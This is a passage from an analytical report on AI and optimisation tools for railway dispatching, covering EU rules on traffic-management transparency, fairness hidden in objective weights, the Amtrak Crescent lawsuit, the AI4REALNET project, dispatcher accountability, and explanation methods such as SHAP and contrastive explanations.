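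The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1184* (2026), on the use of railway capacity, entered into force in June 2026. It repeats the duty of impartiality, adds the word "equitable" and puts the duty directly on infrastructure managers instead of on member states. It also covers software like ADA-PMB more specifically than the directive does. Infrastructure managers will have to publish their rules for handling deviations from the timetable in the network statement, the document that sets out the conditions for using their tracks. Those rules may give some types of traffic priority. They may also set out the procedures, criteria and targets for optimising a "target function", such as total minutes of delay or the time taken to return to normal. An infrastructure manager will therefore be able to replace "punctual trains first" with an optimiser, but it will have to publish what the optimiser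 is meant to achieve.

It is less clear how much detail the infrastructure manager must publish. When companies request the same slot in a future timetable and cannot agree, the same regulation requires the manager to compare alternatives by criteria such as operating costs, travel time, connections, emissions and the number of people and tonnes of freight carried, and to publish "all applicable parameter values". The article on departures from the timetable contains no such phrase. An infrastructure manager could plausibly publish "we minimise weighted delay" without disclosing the weights, although a regulator might find that hard to reconcile with the general duty of transparency.

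The regulation's articles on impartiality and published traffic rules apply only to timetables that take effect from 14 December 2030. Until then, Article 7b of the directive still governs dispatchers' decisions. A separate requirement that digital tools make traffic management transparent applies from the end of 2027, when DB InfraGO also hopes to have its digital link to signallers working. The regulation does not define what would make an optimiser transparent. It also requires infrastructure managers to protect confidential commercial information, which will limit what one company can learn about another's trains.

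ALLRAIL (2026), which represents new entrants to the market, welcomed the regulation as a step towards a more transparent system. But its statement concerns access to track capacity, and a company with a fair place in the timetable can still lose time at junctions.

### What a small gap can prove

The optimality gap is good evidence that the solver did not miss a much better plan, as measured by the objective function. This addresses a competitor's suspicion of carelessness but not of unfairness, because the objective function itself can be unfair.

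If a program counted every minute of delay to Deutsche Bahn's long-distance trains twice and every minute to a rival's once, it would make the rival's train wait whenever the resulting delay was less than twice what the Deutsche Bahn train would otherwise suffer. The solver could bring the gap down to zero and correctly prove the result optimal under that weighting, but the result would still be discriminatory. Nobody has suggested that ADA-PMB weights delays this way, but its gap would look the same if it did.

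Real weights are likely to be less direct, since priorities usually depend on the type of train and not on its owner. The new regulation accepts priority rules of that kind. But if one group runs most of the fast long-distance trains, a higher weight for those trains benefits that group almost as reliably as a higher weight for the group itself. Zieger and Richta state that the objective takes train priorities into account, but they do not give the values.

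The place where a program measures delay can also act as a weight. ADA-PMB minimises delay at customer stops. If it adds up the delay at each stop, a local train held for three minutes before six stops adds 18 minutes to the total, while an express held for four minutes before a single stop adds 4. The program would then send the local train first, even though the express would be held for longer. A freight train that crosses the area without stopping might hardly count, unless the program measures its delay somewhere else. The paper's short description does not settle these points, and a freight company would have good reason to ask about them.

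The 10 per cent limit on the gap applies to the plan for a whole area, but a train company complains about one train. In the earlier example of trains L and E, the two possible orders differed by one minute of train delay. Suppose the best plan for an area causes 58 minutes of delay with the express first and 59 with the regional train first, and the solver has proved that no plan can cause less than 55. The gaps are about 5 and 7 per cent, so both plans would be acceptable. If the solver ran out of time before it found the slightly better plan, the express would wait, and the plan would still be proven to be within the limit.

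An occasional wrong decision in a near-tie is not very unfair, but a long series of them, all against the same company, would be. Because the gap is recalculated every minute, it cannot be used to detect such a series.

The solver, Gurobi, is also hard to follow, and Zieger and Richta call it a black box. It uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases (such as which of two trains goes first) and abandons a case once it can prove that no plan in it will beat the best one already found. A list of abandoned cases does not explain the decision, so in that respect an optimiser has little advantage over a learned model.

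Its main advantage is that people can question the result and check the answer they get. The objective is a written formula, so an analyst can take a saved snapshot, force the other train to go first, solve the problem again and tell the train company how many weighted minutes that would have added. The answer is only as fair as the weights, and the analyst can produce it only if the infrastructure manager has kept both the weights and the snapshot.

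Much of this would also work for a learned model. An analyst could score its plan with the same formula, then run an optimiser for an hour to see how far the plan was from the best one. The objection that a learned model's solutions cannot be proved optimal therefore applies mainly to live operation, where ADA-PMB gives a bound with every recommendation and a learned model alone gives none. Zieger and Richta have a good case for always having such a check, but a weaker one for ruling out learned models altogether. Their own program allows a compromise, in which a learned model suggests a plan and an optimiser verifies it.

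### A learned tool for a train company's own dispatchers

DB Regio, Deutsche Bahn's regional train company, has gone further with machine learning. Zieger and Richta mention that it has tested reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying out decisions in a simulation and being scored on the results. The tool appears to be KI Dispo, which Richta and Deutsch presented alongside ADA-PMB in March 2024.

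KI Dispo is for train companies' own dispatchers, who manage staff, vehicles and passengers, while the infrastructure manager's dispatchers manage the tracks. It runs a digital copy of the network, looks for conflicts and proposes ways to avoid them, but the dispatcher still decides what to do. It can also show the likely effects of an action up to an hour ahead. Unlike ADA-PMB, which is meant to improve punctuality across the whole network, KI Dispo is meant to improve it for the company's passengers.

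That difference in purpose makes a black box easier to accept, because a company choosing between two of its own trains does not have to justify the choice to a competitor. But if the choice requires something from the infrastructure manager, such as a different order of trains at a junction, DB InfraGO has to treat the request as it would any other company's.

The two tools also work with different information. ADA-PMB does not consider whether two journeys need the same vehicle or crew, partly because DB InfraGO lacks the data. It may therefore recommend holding a train whose driver, as the company's dispatcher would know, is due to take out another one. Its objective function does not count the effect on that second train.

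There is no basis yet for judging which method works better. Richta and Deutsch report the Frankfurt results for ADA-PMB but none for KI Dispo, and it is unclear what has happened to KI Dispo since.

### Norfolk Southern and the Crescent

An American lawsuit shows what it can take to enforce a definite legal rule on fairness between trains. Freight railroads own most of the tracks used by Amtrak, the national passenger company, and their dispatchers control Amtrak's trains as well as their own. Since 1973, federal law has required the railroads to give Amtrak trains preference over freight, except in an emergency or when a federal board grants relief.

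In July 2024 the U.S. government sued the freight railroad Norfolk Southern over delays to the Crescent, a train that runs daily in each direction between New York and New Orleans. Norfolk Southern controls more than 1,140 of the route's 1,377 miles. The U.S. Department of Justice's complaint, *United States of America v. Norfolk Southern Corporation* (2024), describes both a pattern of delays and individual decisions. In the year to September 2023, only 24 per cent of southbound trains arrived within 15 minutes of their scheduled time. Between New York and Washington, where Amtrak controls the track, trains were on time at each stop at least 90 per cent of the time on average, but punctuality fell quickly once they reached Norfolk Southern's lines. Freight trains accounted for 60,173 minutes of delay on those lines that year.

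The government then listed delays by date, train number and minutes lost. On 17 February 2024, Norfolk Southern's dispatchers sent the northbound Crescent into sidings three times in Mississippi so that four freight trains could pass, delaying it by two hours. On 16 December 2023, the Crescent followed a slower freight train for 15 miles and lost 40 minutes, although the government believed there had been three chances for it to overtake.

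Some of the delays had causes that no dispatcher could remove on the day. In June 2023 the Crescent followed one freight train for 109 miles and lost two hours and 22 minutes, because the freight train was longer than any siding on the route. The decision to run such a long train hurt the passengers. An optimiser given that train and those sidings might have found no better plan, and a tiny optimality gap would have been correct but would not have reflected the effect of that earlier decision.

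The complaint attributes the decisions to dispatchers, yardmasters, supervisors and other staff, and its account of the violations does not mention dispatching software. Software may have advised them, but the government did not need to know, because compliance with the law depends on whether the passenger train got preference, regardless of how the railroad made its choice.

A definite rule is easier to enforce than a duty not to discriminate, but it can conflict with efficiency. A program that minimised total train delay, weighting all trains equally, might well have held one Crescent for four freight trains too. Norfolk Southern made a related argument when it asked the court to dismiss the case in January 2025. It called the government's reading of the law extreme and predicted gridlock, according to the Trains.com article *Justice Department, Norfolk Southern settle lawsuit over Amtrak’s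 Crescent*. The article also notes that this was only the second such case since 1973.

The two sides settled before the court decided who was right. *Justice Department and Norfolk Southern near settlement deal in Amtrak Crescent case* (Stephens, 2025) reported that they had agreed in principle by July 2025, and they announced the settlement that September. *Norfolk Southern Agrees to Give Amtrak Trains Highest Priority Over Freight Trains* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025) describes the terms. Norfolk Southern promised to give all Amtrak trains the highest priority and to train its staff accordingly. Except in emergencies, a supervisor must now approve any dispatching decision that does not put the Amtrak train first. The railroad must also give the government records of the Crescent's delays and help find their causes, and its vice president of compliance must certify every year that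 it is following the agreement and the law. The government dropped the suit, and the settlement established no liability.

The U.S. Department of Justice reported that the Crescent's delay minutes fell by 53 per cent from 2024 to 2025. The figure comes from the party that brought the case, and it covers delays of every kind. The settlement's terms could not have had much effect during that period, so if the case caused the improvement, most of it probably came from the lawsuit itself.

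## The AI4REALNET project and the dispatcher's share of responsibility

ADA-PMB recommends a plan, which the dispatcher then accepts or rejects. Researchers in AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, think this approach makes poor use of the dispatcher and want software that helps dispatchers reach their own decisions. The difference matters for accountability, because a dispatcher who has a few seconds to press "accept" may have had little part in the decision. Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) and Deutsche Bahn are partners in the project, which runs from October 2023 to March 2027, according to its profile, *AI4REALNET*.

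SBB runs more than 10,000 trains on a typical day, according to *Flatland-RL* (Mohanty, Nygren and colleagues, 2020). Leyli-abadi and colleagues write that SBB's traffic management system, the Rail Control System, monitors those trains in real time and suggests routes to dispatchers. Such systems mostly use operations research, the branch of mathematics behind ADA-PMB's optimiser. Rescheduling will get harder, because SBB plans to add 30 per cent more capacity to its network by 2040, according to AI4REALNET's *AI for the Operation of Critical Infrastructures*.

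AI4REALNET has defined two uses of AI for railways. In one, software recommends options to a dispatcher. In the other, it reschedules trains by itself while a person monitors it, adjusts its settings and judges when it needs retraining. In the automatic version, the supervisor sets priorities and delay thresholds, perhaps weeks earlier, but no person decides whether train L waits for train E. A train company would therefore have to question those settings.

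### Trains that learn to share a track

SBB has a detailed simulator of its network, but experiments on it take too long. SBB, Deutsche Bahn and AI researchers therefore developed Flatland, an open-source simulator that reduces a railway to a grid of squares. Each square holds at most one train, and time advances in equal steps. At every step a train can go forward, turn left, turn right, stop or continue what it was doing. Trains break down at random, which forces the others to adapt.

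Researchers use Flatland mainly for multi-agent reinforcement learning. Each train has its own decision-making program, called an agent, which learns from the scores its choices earn. An agent can receive the whole map as input, or only the tracks ahead as far as the next few switches, with the distance to its destination and any trains in the way. In the 2020 version, agent $i$ received this reward at each step $t$:

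$$r_i(t)=\alpha\, r_i^{\text{own}}(t)+\beta\, r^{\text{all}}(t)+r_i^{\text{penalty}}(t).$$

The first term is −1 at every step until the train arrives and 0 afterwards. The second is 1 once all trains have arrived and 0 until then. The third is a penalty for impossible moves, though the organisers of that year's contest set it to zero. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how much weight a train's own journey has relative to the common goal.

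This reward is an objective function. If each step lasts one minute and we ignore the shared term, every extra minute before a train arrives lowers the reward by $\alpha$, whichever train it is. In the earlier example, the agents would therefore earn the most reward by sending E before L, regardless of how many passengers L carries or whether it is on time. A railway that trained agents this way would have chosen to count train-minutes, perhaps without anyone noticing.

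*Flatland Competition 2020* (Laurent, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) reports that the best entries in the 2020 contest used operations research, not learning. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues, 2026), the project's own attempt to do better, splits the work between two kinds of agent. One decides only whether a train should enter the network now or wait. Its inputs include how full the network is, how much time remains and where the train's two shortest routes would clash with trains already running. The other takes over once the train is moving, and at a switch it can keep to the planned route, deviate or stop.

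Castagna and colleagues ran 50 simulations at each of five difficulty levels, with 7 to 80 trains. At the easiest levels, a conventional planner got the most trains to their destinations. With 80 trains, the new system did best, although only about half the trains arrived. On average, no more than four were in deadlock, permanently blocking one another. All trains ran at the same speed, but the conventional planner and the best earlier learned method were designed for mixed speeds, so the comparison favours the new system.

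Most of the remaining 36 or so trains apparently never set off, although no agent decided to cancel them. The first kind of agent kept choosing "wait" until too little time remained for the journey. A company that asked why its train did not run would find only a long series of short waits, each of which may have been sensible.

*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) argues that dividing a large decision among several agents makes it easier to understand. Each choice does become simpler, but its full explanation can depend on other agents' choices. L's agent may stop because of a prediction about E, whose own agent is reacting to a third train, and the prediction may turn out to be wrong. Saying that L stopped because "E was in the way" would be true but would leave out most of the reason.

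### Four kinds of support and a compliance check

Wäfler, Hamouche and Eisenegger (2025) argue in *The supportive AI framework* that accept-or-reject systems give people an impossible task, because they must judge the output of software that takes into account far more data than they can. They see this as an example of the "ironies of automation", in which people have to supervise technology that exceeds their own abilities. Explanations may not help much. Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments* that people normally do not understand AI suggestions for complex problems and do not engage with the explanations. They compare software that makes such suggestions to a teacher who tells students the answer to a maths problem.

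The project's framework therefore lists four ways to support the person. The railway examples below are based on Hamouche and colleagues' general examples for networks.

| Support | What the software provides | Example for a dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Information and explanations | A map of where conflicts are likely in the next 20 minutes |
| Exploration | A way to try things out | A simulation of what happens if E goes first |
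| Animation | Prompts to think | The question "Which signs led you to expect a queue here?" |
| Mirroring | A picture of the person's own habits | A chart showing that the dispatcher usually puts long-distance trains first |

Transparency and exploration could help with a decision due in a minute. Questions and charts of the dispatcher's habits would mostly have to wait until after the shift. Mirroring could still make decisions much fairer, since a dispatcher may favour one type of train without knowing it.

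Mirroring also creates records about the dispatcher. Hamouche and colleagues suggest replaying a person's decisions and showing where on the screen they looked. Mussi and colleagues envisage software that estimates a controller's stress from bodily measurements. Such data could be useful in training, but after a bad delay a manager could also use it to blame the dispatcher, for example by showing that they never looked at train L. A railway would have to decide who may see these records before it starts collecting them.

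The last element of Leyli-abadi and colleagues' framework is a compliance check, in which a regulatory officer assesses the final decision against agreed measures of trustworthiness. This could work for a power grid operator planning tomorrow's flows, but no official can review a decision made at 10:00 in time for a train that reaches the junction at 10:02. For rescheduling, the check would have to be an automatic test against written rules, a later review of sampled decisions, or both. An automatic test can catch a broken rule, but it can't detect whether a dispatcher chose badly between two permitted plans, or whether decisions repeatedly disadvantage the same company.

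### One disruption on two screens

Suppose a fault closes one of two parallel tracks, so L and E must share the other unless E takes a longer route. Their times and passenger numbers are the same as before. The longer route, which wasn't available last time, would make E 6 minutes late and leave the shared track free.

A recommender that minimises train-minutes would show one line, "E first, L waits 3 minutes", with buttons to accept or reject it. In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a different approach called "evaluative AI", in which the software presents evidence for and against several options and leaves the choice to the person. For this disruption, it might show the following.

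| Option | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| L first | Least passenger delay (480 passenger-minutes); L stays on time | E loses 4 minutes |
| E first | Least train delay (3 minutes) | L loses 3 minutes; 600 passenger-minutes |
| Divert E | L stays on time; track is free for the next train | E loses 6 minutes; 720 passenger-minutes |

The main advantage of the second screen is that dispatchers can use information the software lacks. If E has a faulty door and will be slow at the next station, the case for sending it first is weaker, and the table shows how much the options differ. Errors are also easier to spot. A dispatcher who knows that L is a packed school train will notice if the screen lists only 20 passengers for it, but the recommendation "E first" alone would not reveal the mistake. Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect the approach to reduce both over-reliance (accepting advice without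 enough scrutiny) and under-reliance (rejecting good advice).

The software still has a lot of influence. Somebody chose which three options to show and which figures count as evidence, and a busy dispatcher will probably not think of a fourth option missing from the table. Different dispatchers may also weigh the same evidence differently. A recommender with fixed weights would at least give every train company the same advice in the same circumstances, which matters to an infrastructure manager that has to prove equal treatment. The comparison is easy here only because there are two trains. With thirty, each option is a complete plan for the area, and three plans may be no easier to judge than one.

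Time is the other argument for the recommender. Let $r$ be the seconds a dispatcher needs to read and check a recommendation, $q$ the share of recommendations rejected and $s$ the seconds needed to find another solution by hand. The average cost per conflict is then

$$r+qs.$$

Suppose a dispatcher takes 10 seconds to check a recommendation and 60 to solve the conflict by hand, and rejects 30 per cent of recommendations, roughly the share that staff around Frankfurt did not follow. Each conflict then takes an average of 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 28 seconds. Evaluative AI would save time only if the dispatcher could compare the three options in less than that, which seems possible with two trains but unlikely with thirty.

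The result depends heavily on the assumed 10-second check. If a proper check took 30 seconds, the average would rise to 48 seconds. Dispatchers using a recommender are therefore fastest when they hardly check its recommendations, so a railway that introduced one to save time would be encouraging over-reliance.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues report that an electricity control room already uses GridOptions, a tool based on evaluative AI that presents several plans for relieving overloaded power lines. This does not settle whether train dispatchers should also get several options. GridOptions looks up to 24 hours ahead, so its users often have far longer to decide than a dispatcher with two trains approaching a junction. The closest railway equivalent is a line that will stay blocked all afternoon. A reasonable division would be to use single recommendations for quick conflicts and several options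 for disruptions that leave time to compare them.

### What the project has tested

None of the project's published railway tests involved working dispatchers. The *Periodic Reporting for period 2* on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, covers the work up to September 2025 and contains no results from tests with dispatchers. By then the project had defined 62 performance indicators and 12 test scenarios for its three fields, with procedures for measuring workload, trust and user experience. According to AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols*, all of these are for use in two validation campaigns.

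As of May 2026, CORDIS's list of the project's deliverables and publications, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, included a user evaluation of a decision-support tool for power grids but no equivalent for railways. In a paper published in April 2026, Hamouche and colleagues still describe evaluation studies as an aim of the project.

Several of the project's researchers published another Flatland test in May 2026, *Governed negotiation for human-centric disruption-aware railway dispatching in flatland* (Ließner, Renold and colleagues, 2026). They deliberately avoided machine learning. Their trains negotiate reservations for the stretch just ahead, and fixed rules settle competing claims. One rule guarantees that no train can lose out indefinitely. The design lets a dispatcher read the reason for each local decision and adjust the settings within limits, and it records every change.

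The system resolved all five test disruptions without deadlock, while a stripped-down version failed in every one. The researchers also varied the rule that protects trains from endless waiting and found a steady trade-off between fairness and efficiency. An infrastructure manager could use this trade-off to state openly how many minutes of delay it will accept so that no train waits too long. But Ließner and colleagues state that they did not include user studies, real signalling or timetable constraints. Nobody knows yet whether a dispatcher with four conflicts on the screen would read the system's reasons or change its settings.

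The same gap exists beyond this project. Of the 25 control-room studies that Mancuso and colleagues examined in depth, only 11 involved users in the evaluation. One of the two railway studies among them, by Sobrie and Verschelde, is close to mirroring. It combined personalised explanations with comparisons between colleagues, and the researchers interviewed staff about fairness, reliability and transparency.

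The project's case against recommenders thus rests on psychological theory and on research from other fields. The case is plausible, but the alternative has not yet been tested in a railway control room.

### Whose decision was it?

Suppose the recommender has no passenger figures for L, counts it as nearly empty, and proposes "E first". The dispatcher, who is dealing with four other conflicts, accepts after eight seconds. L waits, and thirty people miss the last bus home. The log shows the proposal, the time and the dispatcher's name.

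Formally, the dispatcher made the decision, since the trains would not have run in that order without the dispatcher's approval. In practice, the dispatcher had little basis for the decision, because eight seconds is not enough time to discover a missing figure that the screen does not show.

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this kind of position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputations of the technology and the organisation that introduced it. British signallers were in a similar position when they had to answer for delays caused by ARS, as they commonly did.

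Defenders of human oversight can reply that a trained person with real authority to refuse is still the best safeguard available. The dispatcher may know about a faulty door, a driver who has just fallen ill or a football crowd on the platform. An official cannot review the decision in time, and the interlocking will grant any safe route, even if it is a poor choice. Mussi and colleagues also want final decisions to stay under human supervision, but they concede that how feasible this is remains an open question.

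The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one is about preventing bad decisions and the other is about blame afterwards. Suppose 40 of every 1,000 recommendations are bad and dispatchers catch half of them. Provided they do not reject many good recommendations, their check is well worth having, because it halves the number of bad decisions. But a dispatcher will have approved each of the 20 that get through. If a railway treated those 20 as the dispatchers' mistakes, it would be punishing the people who had stopped the other 20.

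How much blame a dispatcher deserves therefore depends on whether they could realistically have refused at that moment. That differs between control rooms, and probably between a quiet morning and a bad evening in the same control room.

### What real authority would require

The first factor is how much time the dispatcher had. Mussi and colleagues use the "last time to decide" for power grids, which is the deadline for an action to take effect minus the time needed to carry it out. If the signaller must set the first route by 10:01 and the telephone call takes a minute, the dispatcher has to decide by 10:00. A recommendation that appears at 9:59:50 leaves ten seconds. If the software logged both times, an investigator could see how long the dispatcher had. An approval given in less time than a check requires would be weak evidence of judgement.

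The dispatcher also needs to know what the recommendation leaves out. In the example, "No passenger data for L" would have been the most useful message on the screen, and it takes about a second to read.

A dispatcher who refuses the AI's plan also needs a workable alternative. If refusing means solving the conflict by hand while four others wait, most dispatchers will accept any plan that looks tolerable. A second-best plan, or a simple default such as running the trains in timetable order, would make refusal practical.

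Dispatchers have to be treated the same way whether they accept or refuse a recommendation. If they must justify each refusal but never an acceptance, they will learn to accept the system's recommendations. Requiring a supervisor to approve every exception, as in the Crescent settlement, suits a definite legal duty. Applying that requirement to AI recommendations would turn advice into orders, while the dispatcher would still be held responsible for the decision.

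Skill is harder to secure, because good software erodes it. Mussi and colleagues point out that people who only supervise quickly become less vigilant and more tired, and lose abilities they no longer use. Regular practice without the software would help. Mussi and colleagues propose making the human a "director" who gives instructions to several AI agents and lets them work out the details. A dispatcher might tell the agents to protect the last bus connection at the next station, and would make that choice earlier and with more time to think. It would be fair to make the dispatcher answer for that instruction, but less fair to make them answer for everything the agents did to carry it out, such as holding a freight train forty kilometres away.

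A railway could also test whether its dispatchers have real authority by mixing faulty recommendations into simulator sessions at a normal workload and counting how many the dispatchers reject. It could compare a screen that shows a single recommendation with one that shows several options, to see which helps dispatchers catch more errors and how much time each takes. AI4REALNET already has procedures for measuring trust and workload, but trust ratings alone would not show whether dispatchers catch errors, since they can trust a system and miss its mistakes. If dispatchers let most of the faulty recommendations through, the infrastructure manager could not honestly present their approval as a safeguard.

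Where these conditions hold, it is fair to ask a dispatcher to answer for ignoring something they could see and had time to act on. The infrastructure manager should answer for what it controls, including the weights, the data, the staffing and the number of conflicts it assigns to one person. In the case of the missed bus, the passenger figures for L were missing before the dispatcher saw the recommendation, so the first questions should go to whoever let the software run without those figures.

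## What explanation methods can say about a rescheduling decision

A dispatcher who sees a reason next to a recommendation will probably assume that the program made the recommendation for that reason. Whether that assumption is safe depends on how the software produced the reason. Some methods estimate how much each input contributed to a result. Others make the program take a different decision and compare the outcomes, or rely on rules simple enough for people to read. Railway researchers have mostly estimated the contributions of inputs, usually to explain delay forecasts, but comparing outcomes is a better way to explain which train goes first.

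### Dividing the credit among the inputs

SHAP, a widely used method of feature attribution, estimates how far each input pushed a model's result up or down. It uses the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. The method needs a baseline, meaning an ordinary case to compare with the actual one. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ inputs, and let $v(S)$ be the model's score when the inputs in the set $S$ have their actual values and the rest keep their baseline values. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

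$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The method switches the inputs from their baseline to their actual values one at a time, measures how much the score changes when input $i$ is switched, and averages that change over every possible order of switching.

Take the regional train L and the express E, which need the same stretch of track. E carries 120 passengers and L carries $p$. If E arrives $d$ minutes later than in the original example, sending L first delays E by $4-d$ minutes, and sending E first delays L by $3+d$. Suppose the program calculates the score

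$$120\,(4-d)-p\,(3+d)$$

and sends E first if it is positive. The baseline is 120 passengers on L and no further lateness. On the day, L has 200 passengers and E is one more minute late.

| Passengers on L | E's further lateness | Score | Goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0 min | 120 | E |
| 200 | 0 min | −120 | L |
| 120 | 1 min | −120 | L |
| 200 | 1 min | −440 | L |

The score falls by 240 if L's passengers change first and by 320 if they change after E's lateness. The average change is −280, and the same calculation gives −280 for E's lateness. Together they make up the full drop of 560, from 120 to −440.

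On the dispatcher's screen, this would appear as two bars of equal length. The bars do not show that either change alone would have sent L first. A dispatcher might subtract 280 from 120, get a negative number and guess as much, but the guess would be right only by luck. SHAP would also give each change −280 if the program's score stayed at 120 unless both inputs changed, and then dropped to −440. E's owner might ask whether E would have kept its place without the extra minute. The bars would be the same for both programs, but the answer is no under the first, because L's 200 passengers were enough to hold E anyway, and yes under the second.

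The result also depends on the baseline. If 200 passengers is a normal load for L, the passenger count gets no credit, and E's lateness gets all of the remaining change, −320. Both baselines are defensible, but an infrastructure manager that wanted to blame E's late running would prefer the 200-passenger baseline.

Two inputs give only four combinations to score, but forty give more than a trillion, so SHAP software has to take shortcuts, such as sampling combinations or using the model's structure.

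### Forcing the other order

E's owner is likely to ask why L went first. A contrastive explanation compares the decision with the alternative of sending E first. An analyst can force E to go first and solve the problem again, as with Deutsche Bahn's program. With 200 passengers on L and no further lateness, sending E first gives 600 passenger-minutes of delay, compared with 480 when L goes first.

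The same approach can find the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Here, E would go first if L carried fewer than 160 passengers. If the program gave both trains equal weight, E would go first unless it was more than half a minute later than expected, since $4-d$ is smaller than $3+d$ once $d$ exceeds 0.5. Such thresholds show a dispatcher when the two options are nearly equal, as they are when half a minute would reverse the decision.

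*OptiChat* (Chen, Constante-Flores and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that answers such questions in ordinary language. In one example, a user asks why a plan does not include a steam boiler or a furnace. The system adds a constraint requiring at least one of them, solves the problem again and reports that the cost would rise from $0.673 million to $1.329 million. The system uses Gurobi, the solver in Deutsche Bahn's dispatching assistant, so the technique should carry over to that kind of program.

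Sometimes the alternative is impossible, so there is no outcome to compare. *Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) covers both possible and impossible alternatives for satellites that take pictures on request. If the satellites could have fitted in a rejected request, the explanation gives the loss in value and the requests that would have dropped out. If they could not, it gives a minimal set of conflicting constraints, such that removing any one of them would resolve the conflict. On a railway, the answer to "why not send E into platform 3?" might be that E is too long for the platform and has to open all its doors there, in which case a figure in passenger-minutes would be meaningless.

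These answers take time to compute. Khan's program needed about 0.2 seconds to explain each impossible request when there were 25 requests, but 11 seconds when there were 200. Deutsche Bahn's assistant can already take up to 60 seconds to find a plan, so a second search of the same length could finish after the dispatcher has to decide. For a conflict between two trains, the assistant could calculate in advance what would happen if their order were swapped and show both results together, but it would have to leave less obvious alternatives until later.

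A solver that stops early may also leave the comparison undecided. Suppose the recommended plan totals 100 weighted minutes and the best plan found with E first totals 104. If the solver has proved only that every plan with E first totals at least 95, one of them could still be up to 5 minutes better than the recommended plan. Saying "E first would add 4 minutes" would then claim too much, so the screen should present the 4-minute difference as the best comparison found in the time available.

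### Rules and arguments that people can read

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues argue that for now the only safe way to get a trustworthy explanation is to use a model that people can interpret by design, such as a linear regression or a decision tree. They cite an expert system for a railway interlocking, published in 1991, as an example from a regulated field.

The formula for L and E is readable in this sense, because anyone can enter the numbers and check the result. A decision tree would be easier to use but less exact. It could first check whether L carries at least 160 passengers, in which case L goes first. Below 160, the point at which the order changes depends on L's load. With 140 passengers on L, the order changes once E is about 14 seconds later, and with 100, once E is about 49 seconds later. A tree has to approximate this curve in steps, so it becomes either long or rough. With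 thirty trains, neither a tree nor a formula would be easy to follow.

Readable rules are also of little use if controllers aren't shown them. Schlegel, Jentner and colleagues worked with Rete Ferroviaria Italiana, Italy's infrastructure manager, on *Visual Analytics for Supporting Conflict Resolution in Large Railway Networks*. A rule-based system there already proposed which train should go first, but most controllers did not use it because it gave no reasons. They relied on experience, since the same two trains often came into conflict at the same time every day.

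Their prototype puts "A first" and "B first" side by side, with the predicted timetable and costs of each. It also shows what controllers chose in similar cases before. A decision tree, built from experienced controllers' rules, selects a prediction model for the situation, and the screen lists the three inputs that most influence that model's predictions. Controllers who disagree with the selection can get another model by picking a different branch of the tree. In the paper's second scenario, a controller does this and the advice changes from "B first" to "A first". That makes good use of local knowledge, but it also lets a controller keep trying models until one supports a decision already made. An infrastructure manager that has to treat companies equally would need to log each change of model. The paper demonstrates the screen in imagined conflicts and does not report a trial with controllers.

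In *Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling (Full Paper with Proofs)*, Čyras, Letsios and colleagues (2018) make a schedule readable by treating each possible assignment as an argument. In their nurse rosters, "nurse 1 does task 2" attacks "nurse 2 does task 2" because only one nurse should do the task. A roster is workable exactly when none of its arguments attack each other and together they attack every argument left out. The researchers then add or remove attacks to represent possible improvements and users' instructions.

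Suppose tasks 1 and 3 take one hour each and task 2 takes two. Nurse 1 does tasks 1 and 2 and finishes after three hours, while nurse 2 does task 3 and finishes after one. Moving task 1 to nurse 2 would let both finish after two hours. The program finds this by testing single moves and swaps, then fills in a sentence template to say that moving task 1 would shorten the longest shift.

If this method were applied to the two trains, "L before E" and "E before L" would attack each other. If a dispatcher reported that E could not leave because of a faulty door, "E before L" would attack itself, and no acceptable plan could contain it. The explanation for holding E would then be the dispatcher's report rather than the program's weights, which is what an investigator needs to know. A railway version would need further kinds of attack because trains, unlike the nurses' tasks, have fixed arrival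 times.

Čyras and colleagues prove that their method quickly finds a reason whenever a roster fails one of their tests. But the tests cover only moving one task or swapping two, so a roster can pass them all and still be worse than one reached by rearranging several tasks at once. The same would be true of a plan for thirty trains. The researchers accepted this limit because explaining full optimality quickly would require a fast way to solve problems that computer scientists believe can't be solved quickly.

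### What the railway studies explained

Explaining a forecast is different from explaining a decision. The explanation for a forecast that train E will lose four minutes at the junction might be that E left its last station late. This explanation does not tell E's owner why the program chose to hold E there.

*Explaining Decision-Making in Railway Route Decision Using SHAP And Machine Learning* (2025), from the University of Birmingham, is the study that comes closest to explaining a decision. The researchers trained XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees, on historical railway data to predict route decisions. They then used SHAP to measure the effect of inputs such as track changes and train status. The abstract reports better explainability and reliability in early tests around Derby, but it gives no accuracy figure and mentions no test with signallers. The paper was still unpublished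 in April 2026. If the historical data record the routes that signallers or automatic route setting chose, SHAP can explain why a route resembles those past choices, but it cannot show whether those choices were good.

Two Dutch studies explain forecasts. In *Deep Learning to Identify the Spatio-Temporal Cascading Effects of Train Delays*, Nguyen and Li (2025) trained a neural network on data covering more than 40 per cent of the Dutch passenger railway. The network represents arrivals and departures as points and links them if one can affect another. Its forecasts were wrong by 1.09 minutes on average, compared with 0.97 minutes for a simple rule that assumes a train will stay as late as it was two stops earlier. When the network predicted a delay, it was right 62 per cent of the time, against 61 per cent for the simple rule. The network's average error is also about twice the half minute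 that would reverse the order of L and E.

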